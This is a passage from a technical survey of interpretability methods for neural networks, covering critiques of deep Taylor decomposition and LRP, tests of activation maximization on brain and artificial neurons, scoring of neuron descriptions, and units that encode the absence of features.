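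The corners of the ReLU cause the restriction to linear regions, so one possible remedy is to use a smooth activation function such as softplus, log(1 + e^z), which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. The root point could then lie anywhere, but a good approximation might need a very large number of higher-order terms.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that using a smooth activation function causes another problem. In a ReLU network, the slope in each expansion is constant, so its derivative is zero and drops out of the calculation. With a smooth function, that derivative remains. The relevance at one layer already contains a first derivative, so the expansion one layer down contains a second derivative, and the next a third. A network with n layers leads to derivatives of order n, and Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains behave. Softplus is also never exactly zero, so a softplus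 unit has no root point in the strict sense.

### The bias condition and the constant factor

Two of their other objections concern specific steps in the 2015 derivation. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative so that the origin would always be a root. Sixt and Landgraf reply that the origin can have zero output without being a valid root point. If every bias is −1, all units are inactive at the origin and the gradient there is zero, whereas any input with a positive output lies in a different linear region.

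This is a fair objection to using the origin as a root point, but it doesn't affect the one-layer z-plus rule, which uses the point where the unit first becomes inactive and takes the slope from the active side. The bias condition still guarantees that such a point exists.

The other, more damaging objection concerns how the rules are extended to deep networks. Montavon and colleagues write a unit's relevance as its activation times a factor that they treat as constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that the factor can't be constant everywhere, because a different input can produce a completely different output and so a different amount of relevance. The factor might be constant locally if the root point stays in the input's linear region, but the method has no step that keeps it there.

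A small network shows what can go wrong:

p1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

p2 = max(0, x2)

q = max(0, p1 − p2)

If the inputs cannot be negative, q always equals x1, so x2 has no effect on the output. At (2, 1), p1 is 3, p2 is 1 and q is 2. The z-plus rule passes all the relevance to p1 and then splits it 2 to 1 between x1 and x2, which gives a heatmap of about (1.33, 0.67). So x2 receives a third of the relevance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a general weakness of LRP, which guarantees conservation but, under some rules, gives relevance to features that do not affect the output.

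The constant factor is the cause. The relevance of p1 is q, which equals x1. Written as an activation times a factor, it is

(x1 + x2) · x1/(x1 + x2)

The factor shrinks as x2 grows, which cancels the growth in relevance that appears when the second part is held fixed. An expansion of the true relevance would therefore assign x2 zero relevance. Staying in the linear region does not help, because the output has the same gradient, (1, 0), for all positive inputs. The basic LRP rule gives the correct heatmap, (2, 0), because it passes negative relevance through p2.

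### Testing where the root points lie

Sixt and Landgraf also checked how often the root points of the practical rules fall in the right linear region. They built an untrained network with ten inputs, three layers of ten ReLU units, random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1. They calculated each rule's root points explicitly and confirmed that their heatmaps matched those from Captum, a widely used software library.

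Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient, so a root point lies outside the input's region if the network's gradient there differs from its gradient at the input. If the theory held, the gradients would match for all root points. With the γ rule (γ = 1), they matched for 38.70%. The basic, w-squared and z-plus rules also fell short of 100%. The share of root points in the input's region may be even lower than these figures, because two separate regions can have the same gradient.

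They also checked whether moving from the input to the root point changed the network's output. For the γ rule, 13.85% of root points gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between those root points and the input cannot explain the output.

Sixt and Landgraf argue that a small untrained network is enough, since a single counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the guarantee, but the percentages describe one random network, and training could raise or lower them. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, but they did not test any. Their check also uses the gradient of the whole network, so it may count some root points as failures even though the expansion of the unit in question is exact, as with h2 above. Even so, the γ rule's failure rate of more than 60% is far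 too high to assume that the conditions hold in practice.

### What the derivation can still support

The theory mattered to users because researchers presented it as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview, co-written by Wojciech Samek, that lists a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method" among LRP's main advantages. They also mention studies that used such heatmaps to validate a model or to gain insight into geoscientific questions. If the derivation can support almost any heatmap, it gives no reason to trust a particular one. Sixt's dissertation (2024) repeats the verdict that the method is either under-constrained or no more than gradient × input.

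The developers' 2022 reply to their critics, by Binder and colleagues, is about randomization tests, not root points. Their earlier papers partly address root points. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues described the root point as a free variable of Taylor decomposition and gave criteria for choosing it, which narrow the choice but do not single out one rule. Their 2019 chapter on LRP also advises users to examine the layers of their network and to ask people which kind of explanation they find easiest to understand. This is sensible advice for designing a display, but an explanation can be easy to understand and still be wrong about the network.

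A rule with a weak derivation can still be useful, and anyone can test whether it is. On graphs with planted patterns, *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* found that the ε and γ rules ranked a planted node first every time for the three structured kinds of pattern. The αβ and z-plus rules did so only about 60% to 64% of the time, and put 55% to 67% of the relevance on the planted nodes. All of these rules except the αβ rule with β above zero have a Taylor interpretation, so no one could have predicted from the derivation which would do better.

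Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair the theory. They recommend methods with a more direct justification, such as measuring how much of the input a user can delete or cover with noise without changing the output. These methods define relevance in advance, whereas in deep Taylor decomposition it depends on the choice of root point. Sixt and Landgraf also recommend combining several methods, measures and user tests for high-stakes uses such as making medical decisions or screening job applications.

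## Do synthesized images explain responses to real ones? (2019 to 2026)

Activation maximization does not depend on Taylor's theorem, so the objections to deep Taylor decomposition do not apply to it. Anyone can check how strongly a synthesized image activates the unit it was made for. A high activation is harder to interpret, because networks mostly process ordinary images, which usually activate their units much less.

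### Images synthesized for neurons in the brain

Some of the best evidence for activation maximization comes from neuroscience. In 2019, three research groups synthesized images for individual neurons or recording sites and showed them to animals. Nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, so each group needed a substitute.

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker and Sinz (2019) showed five awake mice thousands of photographs, each for half a second, and recorded more than 2,000 neurons per mouse in the primary visual cortex (V1), an early stage of visual processing. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, accounting for eye position, pupil size and whether the mouse was running. The network reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed. They then ran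 gradient ascent on the network to synthesize images for 150 neurons per mouse, and showed these images to the same mice over the following days.

In the standard account, V1 neurons respond best to oriented edges, which researchers often model as Gabor patches (a few parallel light and dark stripes that fade out at the sides). The synthesized images instead contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. Walker and Sinz compared the synthesized images with the preferred images of a linear model, the best Gabor patches, and the best of 5,000 new photographs, shown both whole and cropped to match the synthesized image in size and position.

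| Comparison image | Neurons with a stronger response to the synthesized image | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model's image | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| Best photograph, whole | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

This was a demanding test because an image that only exploited a quirk of the imitation network would probably not have excited the real neuron. The best cropped photographs also looked very similar to the synthesized images, which suggests that the neurons respond to the same features in natural scenes. However, Walker and Sinz chose neurons that responded reliably and that their models predicted reasonably well, so the results may not apply to all V1 neurons.

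In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) also used an artificial network to synthesize images, this time for V4, an intermediate visual area in the primate brain. The images pushed the activity of chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They could also control the activity of whole populations of sites, though not perfectly.

Carlos Ponce and colleagues synthesized images for neurons without modeling the neurons. Their method, XDream, combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm (Xiao and Kreiman, *XDream*, 2020). The generator draws pictures from codes, a monkey looks at them, and the algorithm uses a neuron's firing rates to produce the next set of codes. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* (2021), the generator is the same CaffeNet-based kind that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues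 used for artificial units. Neuroscience News reported in *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* that the evolved pictures made neurons fire more than any natural image the researchers tried, and came to look like distorted versions of real things.

All three experiments show that synthesized images can drive real neurons very strongly, but the prior affects what the images look like. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured the prior's effect by using responses from the same recording site to guide two generators in the same session. They used the generator from the earlier work, which tends to draw textures, and BigGAN, which draws realistic objects. They analyzed 154 sessions with two macaques and counted a search as successful if it significantly raised the firing rate.

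| Visual area | Successful with textures | Successful with objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex (a later area) | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

At one site in the inferotemporal cortex, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which in the BigGAN picture was part of the bird's neck. Someone who saw only the BigGAN picture could easily conclude that the site detects birds.

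Wang and Ponce also estimated which parts of each picture accounted for the response. The maps for the two generators had a median correlation of 0.13 when they came from the same site and about 0.004 when they came from different sites. This supports the idea that the pictures share local features, but even the same-site correlation is low. Comparing two generators is a good way to separate a neuron's preferences from the features a generator tends to produce, and researchers could do the same for artificial units.

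### What people can predict from synthesized images

If a synthesized image explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to photographs. Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this in 2021, and *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. Participants saw some images synthesized to activate a unit as much as possible and others synthesized to activate it as little as possible. They then chose which of two photographs activated the unit strongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

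Participants did better than chance with the synthesized images, so these were somewhat informative about responses to real images. Participants did better still with natural images that strongly activated the unit, and Borowski and colleagues concluded that synthesized images are "significantly less informative". The task was also easier than predicting ordinary responses, because one photograph in each pair produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one.

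Natural examples may have had an unfair advantage here, because participants could have matched background details, such as the branches around a bird, without knowing what the unit detects. Synthesized images should avoid this problem if, as *Feature Visualization* claimed, they separate what makes a unit respond from what merely tends to appear with it.

In 2021, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested that claim by asking people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. The researchers found no evidence that synthesized images gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did, although synthesized images should have been well suited to the task. This result is more damaging than Borowski and colleagues' result, because people gain less from matching backgrounds when both choices concern the same photograph. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues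 extended this research to larger models in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, whose title gives the main finding.

Geirhos and colleagues investigated why people understand some units better than others. They took 84 units of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) for which Zimmermann and colleagues had measured how well people could tell strongly activating images from weakly activating ones. For each unit, they ran gradient ascent from 20 strongly activating photographs and measured the angle between the gradients at successive steps. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human scores. This is plausible, because a nearly linear unit is more predictable away from its maximum. But a second measure of linearity, based on how far the whole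 search strayed from a straight line, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the human scores. Geirhos and colleagues regard the evidence as very preliminary.

### Following synthesized images through the network

People might do badly because they misread good images, so Geirhos and colleagues devised a check that does not involve human judgment. If a synthesized image of a cat explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the "cat" logit as photographs of cats do.

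They tested this on an ordinary Inception-V1. They used class logits because everyone knows what those units are supposed to detect. They picked ten classes at random and synthesized ten images for each with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In every layer, they then calculated three average similarities: between photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between synthesized images and photographs of the same class (s_syn). The similarity was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Finally, they rescaled the result:

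score = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

For example, if s_same is 0.40, s_diff is 0.20 and s_syn is 0.22, the score is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A score of 1 means a synthesized cat resembles photographs of cats as closely as the photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a useful synthesized image may have unusual colors or textures, and so may activate the early layers differently from photographs. But they argue that it should activate the middle and upper layers similarly, because those layers respond to parts of objects and complex patterns. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones. The rise in the last third is weak evidence against that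 conclusion, because the search makes the last unit respond strongly, which requires activating some of the units that feed it.

Geirhos and colleagues used two other sets of photographs to check whether any unfamiliar image would get a low score. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, and NINCO has none of them. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to one another than synthesized images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is not enough to explain the low scores. Synthesized images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is, but that would hardly make them better explanations.

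The position of features could be a bigger problem. The comparison covers every value in a layer, and in a convolutional layer each value belongs to a particular place in the image. If a synthesized image contains three cat faces near its edges, while most photographs have one in the middle, the same channels may respond to both but in different places, which would lower the correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before the comparison would show how much this matters.

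The experiment also covers only one network and one way of synthesizing images. Methods with other priors may score higher, but not always because their images explain the units better. VITAL, for example, would have an advantage because it copies the distribution of activations that photographs produce in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient. If a unit responds only to grass and its synthesized image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image could pass the check and still mislead people about the unit.

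Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthesized images show arbitrary content while its behavior on photographs hardly changes. They therefore advise against relying on such images to audit a model that someone else trained. For ordinary networks, they recommend using synthesized images to explore ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset images.

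### What a maximum leaves open

Better priors might produce images that pass the check, but Geirhos and colleagues proved that even a perfect search has limits. They considered a function f whose inputs and output all lie between 0 and 1. The user receives an input that gives the function's exact maximum, an input that gives its exact minimum, and both values. The user must then predict f(x) for every other input, using any method. The error is the largest difference between the prediction and f(x) over all inputs.

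A user who knows only a network's maximum and minimum can always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any network and any prediction method, there is another network that reaches the same maximum and minimum at the same inputs, and for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range for some input.

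The proof needs only two simple functions. With one input x between 0 and 1, let

f1(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f2(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

f1 and f2 are small ReLU networks, both with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But f1 stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while f2 has already reached 1 at x = 0.5. A user who sees only the two extremes must make the same prediction for both functions at x = 0.5, so it will be off by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

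Geirhos and colleagues then asked how much the user would need to know about the function in advance. They also considered the easier task of judging whether f(x) is closer to the function's maximum or minimum.

| What the user knows about the function | Can the user reliably predict its value? | Can the user tell which extreme is closer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | No | No |
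| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The method can fail even for weighted sums. For example, x1 and 1 − x2 are both 0 at (0, 1) and both 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. This failure comes from the limits on the inputs. If the inputs have a fixed norm instead, as in the 2009 algorithm, the best input points in the direction of the weights and so distinguishes the two functions. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularization could help with weighted sums in the same way.

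Synthesizing both a maximum and a minimum doesn't, in general, explain a network's responses to other inputs, as the example network from earlier sections shows. Its output f is 3·x1 where x2 is at most 2·x1, and x1 + x2 elsewhere. A second network computes max(0, 3·x1) and ignores x2. With the penalty used before, both networks have the solution (3, 0), with an activation of 9, and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (0, 4), however, f is 4 and the second network's output is 0.

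These are worst cases, and the theorem does not show how often they occur in trained networks. People could still do better than chance in Borowski and colleagues' task without contradicting the theorem, because their guesses may suit the particular units in the study. Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody can currently tell in advance which units those will be, and they leave open whether ordinary training tends to produce units that people find predictable. Synthesized images could therefore still be useful in practice, but the theorem shows that their usefulness would depend on facts about trained networks that researchers have to establish by testing, because the images do not reveal them.

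Measurements suggest that maximum activations are much larger than ordinary ones. In one of Walker and Sinz's mice, the imitation network predicted that, on average, only 1.6% of 5,000 photographs would activate a neuron more than half as strongly as its synthesized image. Only two photographs (0.04%) would exceed three quarters of that level. Nearly all of a neuron's responses to photographs therefore fall in a range that the synthesized image does not describe. Geirhos and colleagues also found that synthesized images usually activate artificial units far more than photographs do. The gap was smaller in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where some photographs activated a unit slightly more than its synthesized image did.

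Walker and Sinz also used each synthesized image as a linear filter, multiplying it pixel by pixel with other images to predict the neuron's responses. These predictions were less accurate than those from the linear model's own image, even though the synthesized image excited most neurons more. The best image for driving a neuron was therefore not the best simple summary of how it responds in general. A synthesized image also leaves out features that lower the activation, because the search selects for higher activation.

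### Units that respond to several unrelated things

A single synthesized image is especially misleading when a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different concepts. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of two values, one from a cat-face detector that can reach 10 and one from a car detector that can reach 9. The image with the highest activation then shows a cat face. Someone who relied on it would predict a weak response to a photograph of a car, which can in fact raise the activation to 9. If the unit adds the two values instead, the image with the highest activation combines a cat face with a car. A viewer could mistake this combination for a single concept, although each part activates the unit separately.

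Walker and Sinz's searches led to the same image from different starting points. They inferred that the selected neurons had few obvious invariances (image changes that leave the response strong), although repeated searches can miss other kinds of preferred input. Later researchers looked for invariances directly. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used the same cycle of recording, modeling and testing to study them in single V1 neurons. In a related analysis of connected neurons, those receiving signals were more invariant than those sending them, a difference that a single best image cannot show.

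It can be hard to tell whether a unit has several meanings. Wang and Ponce note that a neuron might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The neuron may have several unrelated preferences, or the pictures may share a local feature that people overlook because they see whole objects. The curved edge shared by the bird and the brown surface supports the second explanation for that site. Wang and Ponce do not rule out the first explanation in general, and the low similarity between many of their paired pictures keeps it possible.

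### Testing descriptions on new inputs

People usually turn a synthesized image or a set of top images into a short description, such as "dog fur". Researchers can then test whether inputs with dog fur activate the unit and other inputs do not, as they should if the description is right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways to score such descriptions. All of them use two lists, one of the unit's activation on each input and one of whether the described concept is present in each input.

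One example of the problem has a unit that responds only to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of strongly activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of fitting pictures that strongly activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both fit the description and strongly activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

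| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Looking only at a unit's top images amounts to measuring recall. For a unit that responds to pets, "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall, even though "animal" is too broad. Precision doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get a perfect score. A description that mentions only one of a unit's several meanings is also too narrow, and precision won't show it.

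Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two faults into tests. Both start with the correct concept labels for a unit. In one test, they randomly removed half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too specific. In the other, they doubled the number of positive labels by adding random ones, to imitate a description that is too general. A good measure should give a lower score after either change. They ran the tests on image and language models in eight settings, and the table shows how often the score fell noticeably for some of the measures.

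| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half the sample from top inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because they are unreliable for units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 10 of 10,000 images, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. The description's accuracy is 99.9%, but its IoU is only 0.5.

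The last row of the table matters most for activation maximization. Correlation is a good measure on an ordinary sample, but it fails when half of the sample comes from the inputs that activate the unit most. Such a sample has too few weak and moderate responses to show that a description is too general. A synthesized image is even more extreme evidence, because it activates the unit more strongly than any input in most samples.

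Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test on new inputs into the process of describing units. Their method, which they present in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, has three stages:

1. It selects units whose activation at the 99th percentile is many times their median activation, on the assumption that units without such clear peaks may not have a well-defined function. It collects the 20 top images for each.
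2. It crops these images to the region that activates the unit, sorts the crops into groups of similar ones, and uses a CLIP-type model to choose two descriptions for each group from a fixed list.
3. It gives each description to an image generator and measures how many of the new pictures activate the unit more than 99% of the original dataset does. This share is the activation rate.

The groups allow a unit to have several meanings, and the last stage can show that a plausible meaning is wrong. For one unit of a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated pictures of beards activated the unit strongly, compared with 98% of the pictures of curly coats.

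For ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best competing method. However, Ji and colleagues discard descriptions that score below the initial average and then recalculate the average, which is bound to raise it. Without this verification stage, the rate was 72.9%, which is the fairer measure of the proposed descriptions and still well above the best competing method. The method also leaves out units without clear peaks, and its results depend on which images the generator can produce. On a network trained on aerial photographs, which look very different from the generated images, the rate was 75.5%.

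The activation rate is a form of precision, so Oikarinen and colleagues' objection applies to it. If a unit responds to all cats, generated pictures of black cats will activate it every time, and "black cat" will get a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues criticize tests on generated images in general for this reason, because the prompts provide labels only for the pictures made for a concept, not for other inputs that contain it. To measure how much of a unit's behavior a description leaves out, researchers also need ordinary images at every level of activation. LINE's descriptions, for example, scored well on the generated pictures of the CoSy benchmark but predicted activations on real images poorly.

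## Features that matter by their absence (2020 to 2026)

A description of a unit can also be incomplete because it mentions only what activates the unit. If a feature lowers the activation, its absence counts as evidence too. For example, a network can separate Irish setters from Sussex spaniels partly by setter features and partly by the lack of spaniel features.

Activation maximization and deep Taylor decomposition both tend to miss this second kind of evidence. Maximizing a unit's activation removes from the image anything that suppresses the unit. A heatmap divides an output among the features of one input, so it cannot highlight the spaniel features missing from a photograph of a setter. Deep Taylor decomposition also rules out negative relevance, so its heatmaps cannot show evidence against an output even when the suppressing feature is in the image.

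### Inhibition in small circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found suppression by examining the weights between units in InceptionV1. Some units detect curves at a particular orientation, using simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights are positive for simpler detectors with a similar orientation and negative for those with the opposite orientation.

Units that detect dog heads show a similar pattern. Over three layers, one pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored pathway responds to heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. An image synthesized for a left-facing unit would not show this inhibition.

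### Finding the suppressor in the example network

In the example network, x2 suppresses the unit h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2). Maximization with the usual penalty gives (2, 0), which does not show this. The opposite search minimizes the sum before the ReLU, with the same penalty added:

2·x1 − x2 + 0.5·(x1² + x2²)

The derivative with respect to x1 is 2 + x1, which is always positive, so the best x1 is 0. The derivative with respect to x2 is x2 − 1, which is zero at x2 = 1. The solution is (0, 1), where the sum is −1, so the search has found the suppressor. Maximizing the output f also gave an input with x2 = 0, but minimizing f gives (0, 0), because x2 never lowers f.

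The search has to minimize the sum before the ReLU. The activation of h1 is 0 at both (0, 0) and (0, 1), so minimizing the activation would not find x2.

Whether a heatmap for h1 shows the suppression depends on both the input and the rule:

| Input | Activation of h1 | Gradient × input | z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (4, −1) | (3, 0) |
| (1, 3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

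At (2, 0), no input suppresses the activation. At (2, 1), gradient × input shows that x2 lowers the activation by 1, but the z-plus rule does not show this effect.

The bounded-input rule is a partial exception. If both inputs can range from 0 to 4, the rule assigns a relevance of 2 to each input at the point (2, 0), so x2 receives relevance for being absent. But users could easily misread this as support from x2. The rule also works on pixel values, so it can assign relevance to a pixel for being dark but cannot identify a missing object.

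At (1, 3), x2 suppresses h1 completely and both heatmaps are blank, although removing x2 would raise the activation from 0 to 2. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a toy unit for predicting heart attacks, max(0, 0.9·x1 − x2). Here x1 is chest pain and x2 is pain that worsens with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. When both symptoms are present, the output is 0 and gradient-based methods give both a score of 0. In fully connected networks, Dejl and colleagues found conflicts that these methods neglect in an average of 49% of neurons. They propose a method that keeps positive and negative influences separate so that they do not cancel out.

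### A definition and a construction

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, give the general phenomenon a name and a definition. A unit z encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input x lowers the unit's activation:

z(x with the concept) < z(x without the concept)

A concept here is any family of input patterns that affect the unit in the same way, such as pictures of dog snouts. The definition applies to one input context at a time. In the example network with x1 = 2, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers h1 from 4 to 3, so h1 encodes the absence of x2. The output f stays at 6, so a hidden unit can encode an absence that doesn't affect the output.

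Hesse and colleagues also show how to build such a unit. The unit needs a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and positive input that keeps it active when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the bias. In h1, the positive input comes from x1.

Their first demonstration is a small network with hand-set weights, based on a model of how flies detect motion. A fly needs to distinguish movement in one direction from an approaching predator, which creates movement in several directions at once. The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer detects left-to-right motion L and right-to-left motion R, and its two outputs are averages over the image of

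L − R and 0.5·L + 0.5·R

If each motion has a strength of 1, left-to-right motion alone gives outputs of 1 and 0.5, while motion in both directions gives 0 and 1. The first output therefore encodes the absence of right-to-left motion. But both its heatmap for a left-to-right video and the patch that activates it most show only left-to-right motion.

### Other classes and minimal activations

Hesse and colleagues propose two additions to the standard methods. One, which they call non-target attribution, is to explain a class's score on inputs from other classes. If the absence of spaniel features supports "Irish setter", then a heatmap for "Irish setter" on a photograph of a spaniel should give those features negative relevance. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) use a related method, comparing heatmaps for several classes on the same image, but they do so to make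 the heatmaps more specific to a class.

The other addition is to minimize the unit's value before the activation function, as in the calculation for h1. Researchers had synthesized images this way before, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge. Their contribution is to interpret the result as a picture of what must be absent for the unit to activate. They recommend using both additions alongside the standard methods, because neither shows everything by itself.

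For the motion detector, both additions showed the role of right-to-left motion. Hesse and colleagues then trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among 8 to 12 pixels of other colors. After training, the output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from one that responds to green. The standard methods highlighted only the red and blue pixels, while both additions highlighted the green one.

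The additions also showed that the output for "green pixel" had learned to encode the absence of red pixels, even though red pixels carried no information about the class. A network can therefore encode an absence that is not a sensible reason for its answer.

Non-target attribution needs a method that allows negative relevance, such as integrated gradients, which Hesse and colleagues used. The z-plus rule would hide the suppressor on inputs from other classes too, as it does for h1 at (2, 1). Basic LRP and composites that use it near the output can show some contrary evidence, and the negative relevance also helps keep their heatmaps class-specific.

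In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how ResNet-50's hidden units contribute to the highest logit. A strongly active unit can lower that logit, so its activation alone does not reveal the sign of its contribution. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones at other positions. This correlation weakened in later layers, so a later channel's overall effect may be easier to summarize.

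### What a minimum can miss

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues had already objected to minimization in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024). A ReLU outputs 0 for any negative sum, so a very negative sum has no more effect on the network than a slightly negative one. At (0, 1), h1 would be 0 with or without x2. The negative weight changes h1 only when x1 is also present, as at (2, 1).

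They therefore recommend studying "maximally tense" images, which strongly excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They find these images by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its gradient and adding up the positive and negative products separately. For h1 at (2, 1), these totals are 4 and 1. For one curve detector in InceptionV1, some tense images had a curve that excited the unit in one place and a curve that inhibited it in another.

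The most inhibiting images may also be hard to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six image crops that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to pick another such crop and the most inhibiting one from nine options. Participants identified the exciting crop well in all three layers tested. They identified the inhibiting crop significantly better in the first layer, where it often looked like the exciting one with its colors reversed, than in the middle and late layers. The inhibiting images may still be accurate, but people need to see them alongside the exciting ones because they cannot reliably guess what inhibits a feature from what excites it.

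Superposition makes the signs of relevance scores harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute values of six inputs. With 12 hidden units, each input affected only its own output. With fewer units, an input also sent positive and negative signals to unrelated outputs, where they largely offset each other. Negative relevance can come from this interference between overlapping features, so it may not mean that adding the feature would lower the output.

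### Tests on ImageNet classifiers

To test for encoded absences in larger networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 ImageNet images that most activated each unit in the final layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation. To find the "least activating" patches, they searched real photographs for the lowest activations.

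| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

For the vision transformer, ViT-B/16, they used the lowest value at any position in the image, so its numbers can't be compared with the others. In all three networks, the least activating patches lowered the activation much more than random ones. They also tested an earlier method that labels units with expressions such as "A and not B". Patches showing B had almost the same effect as random patches, because "not" in that method means only that the unit's active regions don't overlap with B.

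The least activating patches changed the activation significantly for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer. But Hesse and colleagues had selected these patches for their low activations, so a drop is not surprising. With larger patches, some averages in VGG19 and ResNet-50 fell below zero, so the measurements include negative values that a ReLU would remove. The measurements therefore do not show how much of the suppression reaches the output.

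In a further experiment on ResNet-50, the researchers found the most important channel in the penultimate layer for each correctly classified image, then pasted that channel's eight least activating patches near the image's border. The prediction changed for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses one class may also contain evidence for another. When the researchers prevented the patches from raising any unit's activation, the rates fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. The second comparison better measures suppression alone, and it suggests a real but much smaller effect on predictions.

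Hesse and colleagues also looked at which features suppressed particular channels. Channels that responded to features of one class often encoded the absence of features from similar classes. For example, patches showing Leonbergers suppressed a channel that responded to border collies. This fits the idea that absences help networks tell similar classes apart, but the researchers chose three of eight candidate patches by hand for each illustration. The full sets for two of the channels contained several unrelated concepts.

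### A bias that standard heatmaps missed

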